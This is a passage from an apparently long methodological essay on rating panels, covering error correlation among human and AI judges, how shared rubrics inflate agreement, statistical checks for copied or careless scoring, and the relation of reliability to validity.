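Correlated errors can arise without a shared bias, because some items are hard for everyone. Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing ten answers at random from each item's 100 answers. The simulated people could not influence one another, yet their ten votes were equivalent to only 5.8 independent ones. An error correlation of about 0.08 is enough to cause that loss. But difficulty explains little of the models' much higher correlation. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

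The same concern applies to *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, which attributes its ten experts' rare disagreements to a shared criterion. Hard comparisons could have had the same effect, so the paper also tests the experts within groups of similarly difficult comparisons and simulates experts who face the same difficulties but share no criterion.

Adding many more judges does not help much. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used the same kind of data and found that 32 models were worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes on three tasks. This count depends on what researchers treat as an error. When Li, Yu and Li compared the panel's spread of answers with the full spread of human answers, instead of only the most common human answer, the same models were worth 2.3 to 3.8 people.

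A panel with few effective votes can still be accurate if its members rarely make mistakes. The 21 combinations of model and prompt in *SynthAVE* had an average error correlation of 0.36, which makes them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Even so, an expert checked 100 labels on which all 21 agreed and found no errors.

The formula uses the correlation between errors, and it gives absurd results if we use the correlation between raw scores instead. Three experts with a validity of 0.9 and independent errors are worth three votes. Their scores correlate at 0.81, so the formula would count them as only 1.15 votes. Three people who score at random have a correlation of about 0, so it would count them as three votes.

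Measuring errors requires a reference for each item's quality, and the panel's own average cannot serve as one. Each item's deviations from that average add up to zero, so if k raters have equally large deviations, their average correlation must be −1/(k − 1). The formula's denominator is then zero and the number of votes infinite, regardless of how the raters judged. An imprecise outside reference can also mislead. Afrin and Shihab show that random error in the reference looks exactly like an error that all the judges share, because researchers subtract the same wrong value from every judge's score.

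## What a shared rubric does to the correlation

Researchers usually give every expert on a panel the same rubric, so it influences all their scores. The rubric specifies which features of an item count, how much weight each one gets, and what a 3 or a 4 means. Without it, experts would decide these things for themselves.

Definitions of the score levels mostly affect agreement rather than r. If a rubric described a 4 precisely enough, expert B in the example panel might stop scoring every report a point higher than A. That would raise the panel's absolute-agreement ICC but not r(A,B), which is already 1. Which features a rubric includes and how it weights them can change r, because experts who look for the same things tend to rank the items in the same order. They also overlook the same things, so if the rubric for the Linux exam had left out a valid command, all three instructors could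 have deducted marks for using it without lowering their correlation.

### Two rubrics with the same correlation

Suppose the quality of a report consists of presentation and soundness in equal parts, and the two are unrelated. One expert gives presentation twice as much weight as soundness, and the other does the reverse. Random error makes up a fifth of the variation in each expert's scores. In standard units, with P for presentation and S for soundness, the scores are

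x₁ = 0.8P + 0.4S + e₁

x₂ = 0.4P + 0.8S + e₂

The experts' scores correlate at 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.64. Now both experts use the same rubric. We assume that they follow it exactly and make as much random error as before.

| What the experts score | r between them | Validity of one expert | Validity of their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, no rubric | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| A rubric with equal weight on both parts | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
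| A rubric on presentation only | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Both rubrics raise the correlation to 0.80, so you can't tell from r which one the panel used. The balanced rubric makes each expert slightly more accurate, while the narrow one makes them much less accurate because neither considers soundness. Without a rubric, the average of the two experts' scores is about as accurate as with the balanced rubric, since their opposite preferences cancel out. Real experts may well have similar preferences, and a balanced rubric would then improve the average too.

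### Judges who write their own rubrics

Song and colleagues measured how much the agreement among AI judges depends on a shared rubric. Three judges (Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) scored texts that 32 language models had written for 100 tasks, ranging from fiction to financial reports. In the main study, all three judges used the same checklist for each task. For texts by two of the models, Song and colleagues also varied how much of the rubric the judges shared. The table gives the average correlation between judges.

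| What the judges shared | Texts by DeepSeek-R1 | Texts by Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (each wrote its own rubric) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| The names of five criteria | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| A full rubric written by Claude | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Rubrics prepared in advance and reused unchanged | 0.59 | 0.59 |

A judge working alone first described the type of text and listed the biases that might affect it. It then wrote five criteria for the task and scored the text on them. In the next condition, all the judges had to use the headings content, style, structure, language and creativity, but each wrote its own description of them.

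Song and colleagues conclude that the structure of the rubric accounts for about 62 per cent of the judges' agreement. The figure comes from the first two rows, averaged over the two models. The correlation was 0.24 with separate rubrics and 0.62 with shared headings, so

(0.62 − 0.24) / 0.62 ≈ 0.62

The two 0.62s match by coincidence. The result is the proportion of the correlation under shared headings that disappears when each judge writes its own rubric. It doesn't show that 62 per cent of the agreement in any other panel comes from its rubric.

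Adding the full rubric to the shared headings barely changed the correlation. Claude wrote the rubric, so the third row covers only Gemini and GPT. Their scores had correlated at 0.59 and 0.68 with shared headings, and the full rubric changed those figures by 0.02 and −0.03. One possible reason is that a word like "structure" already means much the same to language models trained on similar text.

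The 62 per cent depends heavily on the low figures for separate rubrics. Elsewhere, Song and colleagues report correlations of 0.43 and 0.53 for what seems to be the same method on texts by the same two models, and they do not explain the difference. With those values, the share would be about 23 per cent.

Separate rubrics may also lower agreement because writing a rubric from scratch adds randomness. Song and colleagues reply that randomness would lower agreement on every kind of text. When judges used their own rubrics instead of the shared checklist, agreement rose by 0.22 for education and 0.27 for academic writing, but fell by 0.06 for literature. They argue that specialist knowledge makes judges agree more in fields with settled standards and reveals real differences of taste in others.

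This reply weakens the objection but does not remove it, because knowledge could raise agreement in some fields by more than randomness lowers it. It also compares separate rubrics with the original checklist, whereas the 62 per cent comes from a comparison with shared headings. The changes in agreement that the paper describes for individual fields all lie between −0.06 and 0.27, which fits poorly with a fall of about 0.18 across all the texts. Differences between fields can raise a pooled correlation, which may explain part of the gap.

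### A blind spot in a pitch deck

The study's best-known example is a pitch deck, a presentation for investors, from an education company in China. With the shared checklist, Gemini gave the deck 9.9 out of 10 and Claude gave it 9.3, and both praised its professional style. According to Song and colleagues, the company's plan relied on for-profit tutoring for schoolchildren, which China had banned in 2021. After the judges recalled what they knew about the sector and wrote their own rubrics, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT gave the deck 3.7, while Gemini's score stayed at 9.9.

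In the paper's appendix, however, Claude and GPT describe the company as a vocational education provider, so the ban may not have applied to it. They mark the deck down for not discussing regulation and for contradictory financial projections. The appendix also gives lower scores under the checklist, between 7.3 and 8.7 on three criteria. In both accounts, the judges agreed on a favourable score while missing a weakness that at least two of them could recognise.

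Judges with separate rubrics sometimes agreed. The three judges, each with its own rubric, gave 4.53, 4.60 and 4.68 to a report on a games company's foreign sales, and all named its invented figures as the main fault. That agreement is more convincing than it would be under a shared rubric, because no common criterion had directed the judges to the fault. The judges could still share blind spots from their training. Song and colleagues had no human scores for comparison and acknowledge that they cannot say which method is more accurate.

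### Clearer wording without better judgement

When raters interpret a rubric differently, an obvious fix is to clarify it. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this on five AI judges from three companies. The judges first applied a rubric clause by clause to a small set of items. A language model then rewrote the clauses on which the judges had disagreed most. As a control, it rewrote the same number of other clauses in the same way. The procedure did not use human scores to choose or rewrite the clauses.

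The clearest results came from 320 news summaries that experts had scored on four qualities:

| Rubric | Agreement among judges (Krippendorff's alpha) | Agreement with experts (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed clauses increased the judges' agreement with one another but did not detectably increase their agreement with the experts (95 per cent interval for the change, −0.037 to 0.021). On two other datasets, of medical conversations and chat replies, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

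Han and Kim suggest that the editing model had to choose one reading of an ambiguous clause without knowing which one the experts had used. If a clause requires a summary to contain "the important information", for example, that could mean the main event or everything a reader needs to understand it. Choosing one reading makes the judges' scores more alike, but moves them away from the experts' scores if the experts had the other in mind. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and a small set of human scores or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

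The result is suggestive, but the study could easily have missed a real benefit. It compared the experts with the average of all five judges, and averaging had already removed most of the judges' random error. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the rise in alpha would increase the reliability of that average only from about 0.87 to 0.90. If the rewriting had only removed noise, tau would have risen by less than 0.01, well within the interval. Han and Kim did not test whether the two rubrics were equivalent, and they warn against reading the result as proof of no change. Three of the five judges and the editor were versions of Claude, so the new wording may have suited those judges especially well.

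### An evaluation with the developers' own rubric

In the studies by Song and colleagues and by Han and Kim, the rubric affected only the judges. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, it also shaped the AI being judged. In each of 58 simulated cases, the AI audiologist and one of 17 practising audiologists held separate text consultations with a patient played by a language model. Two of four specialist raters then scored each transcript blind on a 21-item rubric. The AI averaged 4.30 out of 5, compared with 2.96 for the human audiologists, and scored higher in all 58 cases.

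The same 21 items and score-level descriptions had guided the AI's development. The AI had practised on 73 other cases, and after each consultation a language model scored the transcript on the 21 items and drew lessons from it. The most useful lessons became 19 written rules that the AI followed in the evaluation. The human audiologists never saw the rubric.

The largest difference, 1.92 points, was on an item about helping the patient act on the advice. A top score required a written summary, a plan for trying out a device, communication tips and a follow-up checkpoint. An audiologist who gave sound advice but no written summary lost points for omitting something nobody had told them to provide. Several of the AI's rules match items on the rubric, such as checking that the patient has understood and responding to their emotions, so raters could reward the AI for following the rubric even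 without knowing which transcripts were its own. The authors acknowledge that blind rating does not by itself remove this circularity.

Agreement among the raters cannot show whether the shared rubric biased their scores. Their ICC of 0.57 and pairwise correlations of up to 0.92 pool the AI's transcripts with the humans', and the 1.35-point gap between the two groups accounts for about 60 per cent of the variation in the average scores. A high correlation therefore largely shows that the raters all preferred the AI's transcripts, and the rubric may have caused part of that preference.

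Even with a shared rubric and an hour of training that included three practice cases, the raters differed greatly on the size of the AI's lead:

| Rater | Average for human audiologists | Average for the AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 3.62 | 4.81 | 1.19 |
| R2 | 3.37 | 4.01 | 0.64 |
| R3 | 2.43 | 4.77 | 2.34 |
| R4 | 2.37 | 3.74 | 1.38 |

R3 scored only Chinese consultations. Without R3, the AI's lead in the Chinese cases falls from 1.75 to about 1.3 points. The study cannot show whether R3 was unusually harsh on the human audiologists or, as a native speaker, more sensitive to their weaknesses.

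The authors' review of the 19 rules shows what a rubric can miss. One rule discourages urgent referral and treatment for sudden symptoms if a specialist has already seen the patient, even if the symptoms are getting worse. The authors warn that this could conflict with a clinical guideline on sudden hearing loss. Another rule tells the AI to list anxiety and depression as diagnoses, which is usually outside an audiologist's role. Both rules came from a process that kept lessons according to how much they seemed to help under the rubric. High rubric scores did not reveal these problems, though the rules may not have affected any of the 58 cases.

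Some of the findings still hold. All four raters scored the AI higher on average, and in 107 of the 115 cases where one rater scored both consultations, the AI scored higher. Its lead stays between 1.10 and 1.60 points when any one rater is left out. Both raters failed 17 human consultations but only one AI consultation on referral to more urgent or specialist care, a difference that is hard to explain by style alone. The rubric also draws on published guidance for audiology and for communication between doctors and patients, so a high score is some evidence of a good consultation.

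The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the title's, that an AI that had practised on the rubric met it much better than audiologists who had never seen it. Several authors work for Orka Labs, which develops hearing technology, and this is another reason to test the AI on criteria it did not practise on.

### The case for rubrics

Panels still have good reasons to use rubrics. Without one, a low correlation may only mean that the experts were answering different questions. One may score a report for its originality and another for its usefulness to a client, which makes the average of their scores hard to interpret. Outsiders can also criticize a written rubric, which they can't do with criteria that exist only in an expert's head. Anyone who reads the checklist for the pitch deck, for example, can point out that it needs a criterion on regulation.

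*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that rewrote disputed clauses, found that rubrics can also make scores more accurate. Five AI judges scored 45 long research reports using increasingly detailed instructions, and two specialists in the subject rated each report for comparison.

| What the judges received | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Correlation with specialists |
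|---|---|---|
| A request for an overall score | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Broad criteria added | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Detailed items added | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Specialist guidance on the topic added | 0.55 | 0.73 |

Broad criteria lowered agreement among these judges, whereas shared headings raised it in the study by Song and colleagues. This may be because the judges started from different points. Song's judges began with separate rubrics, so they were scoring different things. Judges who give an overall score may already have a similar idea of quality, and dividing it into parts gives them more to disagree about.

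The guidance in the last row raised both agreement and accuracy. For each topic, a specialist had listed what an adequate report must contain, and another had checked the list. Unlike the rewritten clauses in Han and Kim's study, the guidance gave the judges knowledge they might have lacked. The correlation of 0.73 is still below the 0.81 between the two specialists. Some of the improvement may reflect opinions that specialists share, because specialists both wrote the guidance and supplied the ratings.

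But a rubric can't replace knowledge of the subject. In *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026), language models from 2024 applied rubrics that GPT-4o or Llama had written. The judges' ICC ranged from 0.40 to 0.81 across criteria on replies in everyday conversations, but was below 0.20 for every criterion on summaries of biomedical papers. With Llama's rubric, for example, the ICC for coherence was 0.79 on the conversations and 0.05 on the biomedical summaries. The judges were also less accurate on the biomedical summaries. When they used rubrics written by people, their scores correlated with human scores at no more than 0.30, compared with about 0.8 on the conversations.

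### Designs that separate rubric from judgement

An easy way to estimate a rubric's effect is to ask each expert for an overall score before showing them the rubric, because experts who have just worked through a rubric are likely to base their overall score on it. Researchers can then correlate one expert's overall score with another expert's rubric score. In the invented example with presentation and soundness, the experts' rubric scores had a correlation of 0.80 with either rubric. But the correlation between one expert's overall score and the other's rubric score averages 0.76 for the balanced rubric and only 0.54 for the rubric on presentation. The lower correlation shows that the presentation rubric leaves out something the experts care about. The check can't detect this omission if the experts also ignore soundness in their overall scores.

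Another approach is to have two groups of specialists write rubrics without consulting each other. Two of four experts then score the reports with one rubric, and two with the other. If scores correlate at 0.9 between experts using the same rubric and at 0.7 between experts using different ones, part of the higher figure comes from the shared rubric. Changing the pairs halfway through the reports would make the result depend less on which two experts happen to think alike. Agreement between experts with different rubrics is stronger evidence that the scores reflect a quality in the reports themselves, although both groups of specialists may have had the same training and blind spots.

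Such a comparison needs more reports than the example panel has. If the two correlations are treated as unrelated, the difference between 0.9 and 0.7 is about two standard errors with 30 reports, but less than one with eight. Siro and colleagues came close to this design by using rubrics from two different models, but they published comparisons only between judges who used the same rubric, so their results do not show whether scores under the two rubrics agree.

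When a system was developed with a rubric, as the AI audiologist was, the most useful change is to evaluate it on criteria its developers have not seen. People who had no part in building the system could write these criteria, and the raters could also say which of the two consultations they would want for their own patient. Separately, giving the human audiologists the original rubric before their consultations would show how much of the AI's lead came from knowing what the raters would look for.

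## Checks for copying and mechanical scoring

Experts' scores can be similar because the experts honestly applied the same rubric or because they copied. To tell these causes apart, researchers need evidence of how the experts worked, most of which they can collect only during scoring.

### Arrangements for the scoring itself

The simplest safeguard is to have each rater log in separately and see only their own scores, as in the Linux study. Raters then can't see colleagues' scores on the screen, but they can still phone each other. Giving each rater the items in a different random order makes such calls less useful, because report 14 for one rater may be report 3 for another. It also keeps tiredness from affecting everyone's scores for the same reports.

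Raters should also lock in their scores before any discussion or outside help. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience first worked alone to score 12 teaching videos on ten criteria. In a second round, they saw an AI judge's score and reasons for each criterion and could change their own scores. The study had altered some of the AI's scores as a test. Where the AI's scores were unaltered, Krippendorff's alpha for the panel rose from 0.38 to 0.50.

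Dong and colleagues take the rise in agreement as evidence that the AI helps experts reach more consistent judgements. But all 12 raters had seen the same AI scores, so their agreement would probably have risen even if those scores had been poor. The raters' average error also fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, though the researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments. Measured against the average of the raters' own first-round scores, the improvement was 0.10 points. Without the locked first round, readers would have seen only the alpha of 0.50 and could not have told how much of that agreement came from the AI.

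Time logs show whether a rater had enough time to read the items. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked readers to compare pairs of excerpts, one by a trained writer and one by an AI model, without saying which was which. They excluded readers who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. Each excerpt was up to 450 words long, so finishing the longest pairs in that time would mean reading 1,800 words a minute. The rule excludes people who cannot have read the texts, but not those who skim the first paragraph of each or leave the page open without reading.

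Raters may also have a chatbot do the scoring. NORC, an American research organisation, notes in a review of survey fraud that AI-generated survey answers increased markedly after the release of new generative AI programs. Researchers should ask raters which tools they used and make clear that they won't lose their fee for answering honestly.

Chakrabarty and colleagues required readers to justify each choice in two or three sentences that referred to the text. The researchers flagged readers whose explanations were generic, off-topic or at odds with their choice. They also ran the explanations through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and excluded anyone who had used AI to write them.

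A clean Pangram result makes it less likely that a reader gave the whole task to a chatbot, but the reader could still have asked a chatbot which excerpt was better and justified that choice in their own words. Pangram can also miss AI text. It detected 97 per cent of the study's excerpts from AI models given ordinary instructions, but only 3 per cent of those from models trained further on a single author's books.

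### Guessing the source

Blinding fails if raters can recognise the source from the text. To test for this, researchers can ask each rater, after they have scored every item, to guess who or what produced each one. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) asked a similar question in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*. Five admissions officers at an American university each read up to 100 real application essays, half of them AI-written according to a detector, and rated each essay's quality and how likely it was that AI had written it.

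The officers' guesses about which essays AI had written had an AUC of 0.70, the probability that a randomly chosen AI essay drew more suspicion than a randomly chosen human one. An AUC of 0.5 would mean the officers could not tell them apart. The officers also gave lower quality scores to essays they suspected, even after Isley and colleagues adjusted for an automated measure of quality and for the detector's verdict. After the same adjustment, whether AI had actually written an essay made no detectable difference to its score.

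Guesses no better than chance show that raters could not identify the sources, but the raters' suspicions may still have affected the scores. Raters who share a mistaken idea of what AI writing looks like will mark down the same items, so their scores will correlate more strongly. Researchers should therefore compare the guesses with the scores as well as with the true sources. Accurate guesses don't prove bias, because raters may have attributed the weaker items to the weaker source.

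The answers are only useful if raters try to guess. One officer gave nearly every essay a 2 on the six-point scale of suspicion, so those ratings are little help in judging whether the blinding worked. The officers also answered after every essay, which may have led them to look for signs of AI in the next one. Asking at the end avoids this, but raters may have forgotten some items by then.

### Comparing what is left over

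Some statistical checks look for pairs of raters with the same quirks. For each score, researchers subtract the report's average across raters and the rater's average across reports, then add back the overall average. The remainder, called the *residual*, measures how far the rater departed from the panel's average for that report, after allowing for the rater's strictness. Two raters' residuals should be more alike if one copied the other than if they judged separately.

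The next step is to correlate the residuals of each pair of raters. Because the residuals for each report add up to zero, honest raters' residuals in a panel of four correlate at about −0.33, not 0. The table gives the expected correlations for such a panel when the raters' errors are independent and equally large, and in two cases where something is wrong.

| Pair | All judged separately | B copied A | D's errors three times as large |
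|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.33 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| A and C, B and C | −0.33 | −0.65 | 0.20 |
| A and D, B and D | −0.33 | −0.65 | −0.68 |
| C and D | −0.33 | −0.14 | −0.68 |

In a panel of four, if B copies A, only their residuals correlate positively, whereas a careless rater makes the residuals of the other three correlate positively with each other. The check needs at least four raters, because in a panel of three C's residual is always the sum of A's and B's with the sign reversed, and the two cases can produce the same correlations. Suppose B partly copies A, so that their errors correlate at 0.8 and their residuals at 0.36. If instead nobody copies but C's errors are three times as large as the others', all three residual correlations are the same as before.

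The check also needs many reports. A panel of four has six pairs of raters, and the highest of their correlations will sometimes be well above −0.33 by chance. With eight reports, one pair of honest raters could easily reach 0.6, but with 100 reports, anything above about −0.10 would be unusual.

A clean result on a large set of items makes it unlikely that one rater followed another closely. It does not rule out a source that the whole panel used, because subtracting each report's average removes whatever all the raters share. If all four raters pasted the reports into the same chatbot and adjusted its scores a little, only their adjustments would remain. A suspicious result may have an innocent explanation, since two raters from the same specialty may differ from the others for the same good reasons.

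### Rare scores in common

If most reports get a 4, two raters both giving a 4 is weak evidence of copying. Both giving a 2 to a report that everyone else liked is stronger evidence. Examiners use the same idea when they compare students' wrong answers. The Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, uses the K-index to judge whether two test takers share unusually many.

Researchers can list the reports that each panel member scored at least two points from the median of the other members' scores, then count how many reports each pair of lists has in common. Suppose two experts each give unusually low scores to four of 40 reports, and three of those reports are the same. If they had chosen their four reports independently and at random, the probability of at least three in common would be about 1 in 630. A panel of five has ten pairs, so the chance of at least one such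 match in the panel would be about 1 in 63.

However, the flagged pair may be the panel's two best experts, who both noticed a serious flaw that the others missed. Written reasons help distinguish this from copying. Two raters who describe the same flaw in different words probably both found it, whereas a copier may be unable to explain the score.

A check that finds no copying is only weak evidence that experts scored independently. Lewis and Thayer (1998), in *The Power of the K-Index (or PMIR) to Detect Copying*, found that the index cannot detect copying from someone who made no mistakes, and that it often misses substantial copying even when the source made many. Likewise, copying from an expert whose scores are always close to the panel's would be hard to detect, because that expert has no unusual scores to copy.

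### Methods from examinations

Other examination methods count all matching answers and compare the total with the number to expect without copying. Romero, Riascos and Jara (2014), in *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications*, use this formula:

z = (M − Σπᵢ) / √[Σπᵢ(1 − πᵢ)]

M is the number of questions to which two students gave the same answer, and πᵢ is the probability that they would match on question i without copying. The version that worked best treats one student's answers as fixed and estimates how likely the other student was to choose them, based on the other student's ability and the difficulty of each question.

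Suppose two experts score the same 40 reports, and honest experts would give matching scores on each report with a probability of 0.45. Honest experts would then match on about 18 reports, with a standard deviation of 3.1, so 30 matches would be 3.8 standard deviations above the expected number. With only eight reports, about one honest pair in 600 would match on all of them. If nearly all the scores are 4s and the probability of a match is 0.8, about one honest pair in six would match on all eight.

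πᵢ is hard to estimate for a panel, which has only three to five scores for each report. Romero and colleagues had answers from at least 44,000 students for each of 12 national exams in Colombia. They also tested their indices on pairs of students who had sat the exam in different rooms and so could not have copied from each other. With a threshold meant to flag one honest pair in 1,000, the best index flagged between 0.5 and 1.1 pairs per 1,000, depending on the exam, while another flagged up to 2.6. Evaluators could run a similar check on raters from different institutions who have never met.

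Romero and colleagues warn that students with similar backgrounds tend to give similar answers, so an index cannot prove that anyone copied. The Colombian authorities use the results to find suspicious examination rooms rather than to accuse individuals. If more than 60 per cent of the students in a room are suspected of copying, the whole room retakes the exam under closer supervision. For a panel, the equivalent is to check the time logs and have new raters score the reports.

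Testing many pairs also produces false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest pairs, a panel of five honest raters has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one flag. *Detecting suspicious persons in multiple-choice tests* (Uçar and Doğan, 2026) reduced false alarms in simulated exams by first finding students with odd answer patterns and then comparing them only with the people sitting next to them. Panels could similarly compare only raters who were able to copy from each other, such as those who share an office.

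Facets, a program for analysing ratings, makes a similar comparison for panels. It estimates each item's quality and each rater's strictness and works out how often raters should give exactly the same score. According to Winsteps' *Table 7 Agreement Statistics*, part of the program's documentation, raters may be acting as independent experts if they match about as often as expected, and as "rating machines" if they match much more often. The higher agreement does not necessarily mean copying, since organisations often train raters to behave like machines, with exact agreement of 90 per cent or more, according to Winsteps' *Inter-rater and intra-rater Reliability*.

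### Near-duplicates in surveys

Survey researchers worry about interviewers who copy a real interview and change a few answers. Kuriakose and Robbins (2015), in *Don't Get Duped*, point out that copied interviews pass many standard checks because the expected relationships between the answers still hold. Scores copied from a careful colleague can also pass such checks, because they have a sensible spread and pattern across criteria.

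Their test finds the highest share of answers that each respondent has in common with any other respondent. They considered a match above 85 per cent suspicious, and a survey suspicious if more than 5 per cent of its respondents had such a match. Nearly one in five of the international surveys they examined failed.

In *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys* (2016), Simmons, Mercer and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, replied that honest answers can also match this closely. If two people have a 95 per cent chance of agreeing on each of 100 questions, they will almost never agree on all 100, but there is a more than 99 per cent chance that they will agree on at least 85. The share of close matches rises when a survey has fewer questions, fewer possible answers, more respondents or a more uniform population.

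The share of respondents who gave nearly the same answers as someone else varied widely in Pew's own closely monitored telephone surveys in the United States. In four political surveys, between 12 and 39 per cent of respondents matched another respondent on more than 85 per cent of the questions. On 41 questions from a survey about religion, 39 per cent of Mormons did, compared with 1 per cent of Jews.

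Robbins replied in Good Authority's *Yes, you can trust international surveys. Mostly* (2016) that 85 per cent was "not a magic number" and that the test only flags surveys for further investigation. He also acknowledged that Pew had identified a false alarm. The dispute is therefore more about how often the test is wrong than about what a flag means.

Expert panels have most of the features that lead honest raters to give nearly identical scores. They score few items on a short scale, and their members often share the same training. A fixed similarity threshold would be even less reliable for them than for surveys.

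The method also misses some copying. In the example panel, it would not flag A and B, whose scores never match but whose residuals are identical. Simmons and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of evidence and find it especially promising to record how long each part of an interview takes.

### Checks on one rater at a time

Researchers can include a few items twice, far apart and perhaps in a different layout, and compare the two scores each rater gives. Large differences suggest careless marking or an ambiguous rubric. A rater who picks numbers from 1 to 5 at random has a 52 per cent chance of being within one point of their earlier score on any one repeated item, but only about a 4 per cent chance of doing so on all five if five items are repeated.

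Consistent scores on repeated reports rule out little except random marking. A rater who gives every report a 4 is perfectly consistent, and so is one who scores by length. Raters may also recognise a repeated report and remember their earlier score.

Researchers can detect near-constant marking by checking the spread of each rater's scores. When a panel scores several criteria, they can also check how strongly each rater's scores on different criteria correlate. If most raters' scores for clarity and accuracy correlate at about 0.4 but one rater's correlate at 0.95, that rater may have formed a general impression of each report and used it to score both criteria, a tendency known as the *halo effect*.

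The comparison with the other raters matters because good reports are often both clear and accurate. If the whole panel has the same tendency, the comparison will not reveal it. Including a report that is clearly written but wrong gives a more direct test.

### Planted errors

A planted error is a mistake that researchers put into an item on purpose, such as a total that contradicts the table above it. A rater who gives the item full marks for accuracy probably did not read it closely.

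Dong and colleagues planted errors in the AI judge's scores rather than in the videos, and checked whether the experts noticed them during the second round. Each altered score differed from the AI's original by at least two points. After removing cases in which the right answer was unclear or required outside knowledge, they had 26 altered scores, 17 too low and nine too high. The experts knew the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

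If a rating of 1 or 2 on a five-point agreement scale counts as a catch, the experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the AI's good scores. They caught 29 per cent of the errors when the altered score was two points off, 41 per cent at three points and 55 per cent at four. Dong and colleagues conclude that the experts used the AI critically. The experts did not simply accept its scores, but they missed more than half the planted errors.

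The catches are also weaker evidence of careful viewing than they seem. Every expert had already scored the videos and could spot an altered score by comparing it with their own, without watching the video again. Putting errors in the items themselves would avoid this problem.

One missed error is weak evidence of carelessness. If attentive raters catch 44 per cent of planted errors and inattentive ones flag 10 per cent by chance, about 6 per cent of attentive raters would miss five out of five, compared with 59 per cent of inattentive ones. A rater who misses all five therefore deserves a closer look, but should have a chance to explain.

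A rater who catches the planted errors could still have copied from a colleague who caught them. Researchers can check for this by planting different errors for different raters. If rater B marks down a report whose error appeared only in rater A's version, B may well have seen A's score. The researchers must leave the reports with different errors out of the main results, since the raters did not all score the same text.

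A careful rater may also miss an error through lack of knowledge. One of the teaching videos said that DNA is copied in prophase I of cell division, a mistake that nobody had planted. Copying happens earlier, in interphase. The AI judge noticed the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored alone, and one commented that they did not know enough to judge it. Before using a planted error to test attention, researchers should check that people with the panel's expertise can recognise it when they look for it.

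## What would show that the scores are valid

The 12 experts who missed the mistake about DNA show that separate, honest scoring doesn't make scores valid.

Validity also depends on what the scores are for. *Validity*, a chapter of an online textbook on psychological assessment, quotes the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which define validity as how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. A panel's scores could be valid for ranking five AI tutors but not for deciding whether any of them is safe for children.

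### How reliability limits validity

Suppose an expert could score the same report many times, forgetting it each time. The average of those scores would be the expert's steady view of the report, and the differences from the average would be random error. Reliability is then the share of the variation in scores that comes from steady views. If the random error is unrelated to the reports' true quality,

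validity = √reliability × (correlation between the expert's steady views and true quality)

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so validity cannot exceed the square root of reliability. For example, a reliability of 0.25 limits validity to 0.5.

High reliability does not show that an expert's scores correlate with true quality, because an expert who scores by length is also consistent. Low reliability does rule out high validity, though.

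The ceiling doesn't hold if the same random error affects both the scores and the measure of quality. An expert in a bad mood may score a report harshly and then advise a client against using it. The mood pushes the score and the advice in the same direction, so their correlation can exceed the ceiling.

Researchers can also calculate the ceiling on validity from the wrong figure. In most panels, each expert scores each item once, so researchers use the correlation between experts as the reliability, which treats each expert's steady personal views as error. In the invented example of one expert who favours presentation and another who favours soundness, the scores correlated at 0.64, which implies a ceiling of 0.80, but each expert's validity was 0.85. Random error made up only a fifth of the variation in each expert's scores, so their reliability was 0.80 and the ceiling was 0.89.

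A weak second expert can also make the ceiling on validity look too low. If one expert has a validity of 0.9, the other has 0.3 and their errors are independent, their scores correlate at only 0.27. The ceiling then appears to be 0.52, the square root of that correlation, which is far below the better expert's validity.

Workplace psychologists have argued over this use of correlations between raters. Murphy and DeShon (2000), in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*, point out that supervisors differ systematically, so the variation between them is not random error. They show that the correlation can be higher or lower than the true reliability. They recommend generalizability theory, which divides the variation in scores among its sources, much as the analysis of variance did for the example panel.

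Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability*, reply that correlations between raters do measure reliability and that Murphy and DeShon confuse reliability with validity. They add that accepting Murphy and DeShon's argument would leave psychology without a usable model of measurement. Murphy and DeShon answer in *Progress in psychometrics* (2000) that a measurement model should be closely tied to an account of how the scores come about.

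Which figure is better depends on the question. If a company wants ratings that mean the same thing whichever supervisor gives them, a supervisor's personal views are a kind of error, so the correlation between supervisors is a sensible measure. If it wants to know how well one supervisor judges, the correlation can mislead, as it did for the two experts above.

The choice of reliability estimate affects published results because researchers often divide a correlation by the square root of the reliability to estimate what it would be without measurement error. If a hiring test correlates with job ratings at 0.30, the corrected correlation is 0.42 for a reliability of 0.50 but 0.36 for a reliability of 0.68. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024), which found a reliability of 0.68 for non-managerial jobs, advises against using one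 overall average for all jobs.

Neither side of this dispute supports the argument from high correlation. Schmidt and colleagues defend the correlation between raters as a measure of reliability but treat validity as a separate question.

### Two reliable panels that disagree

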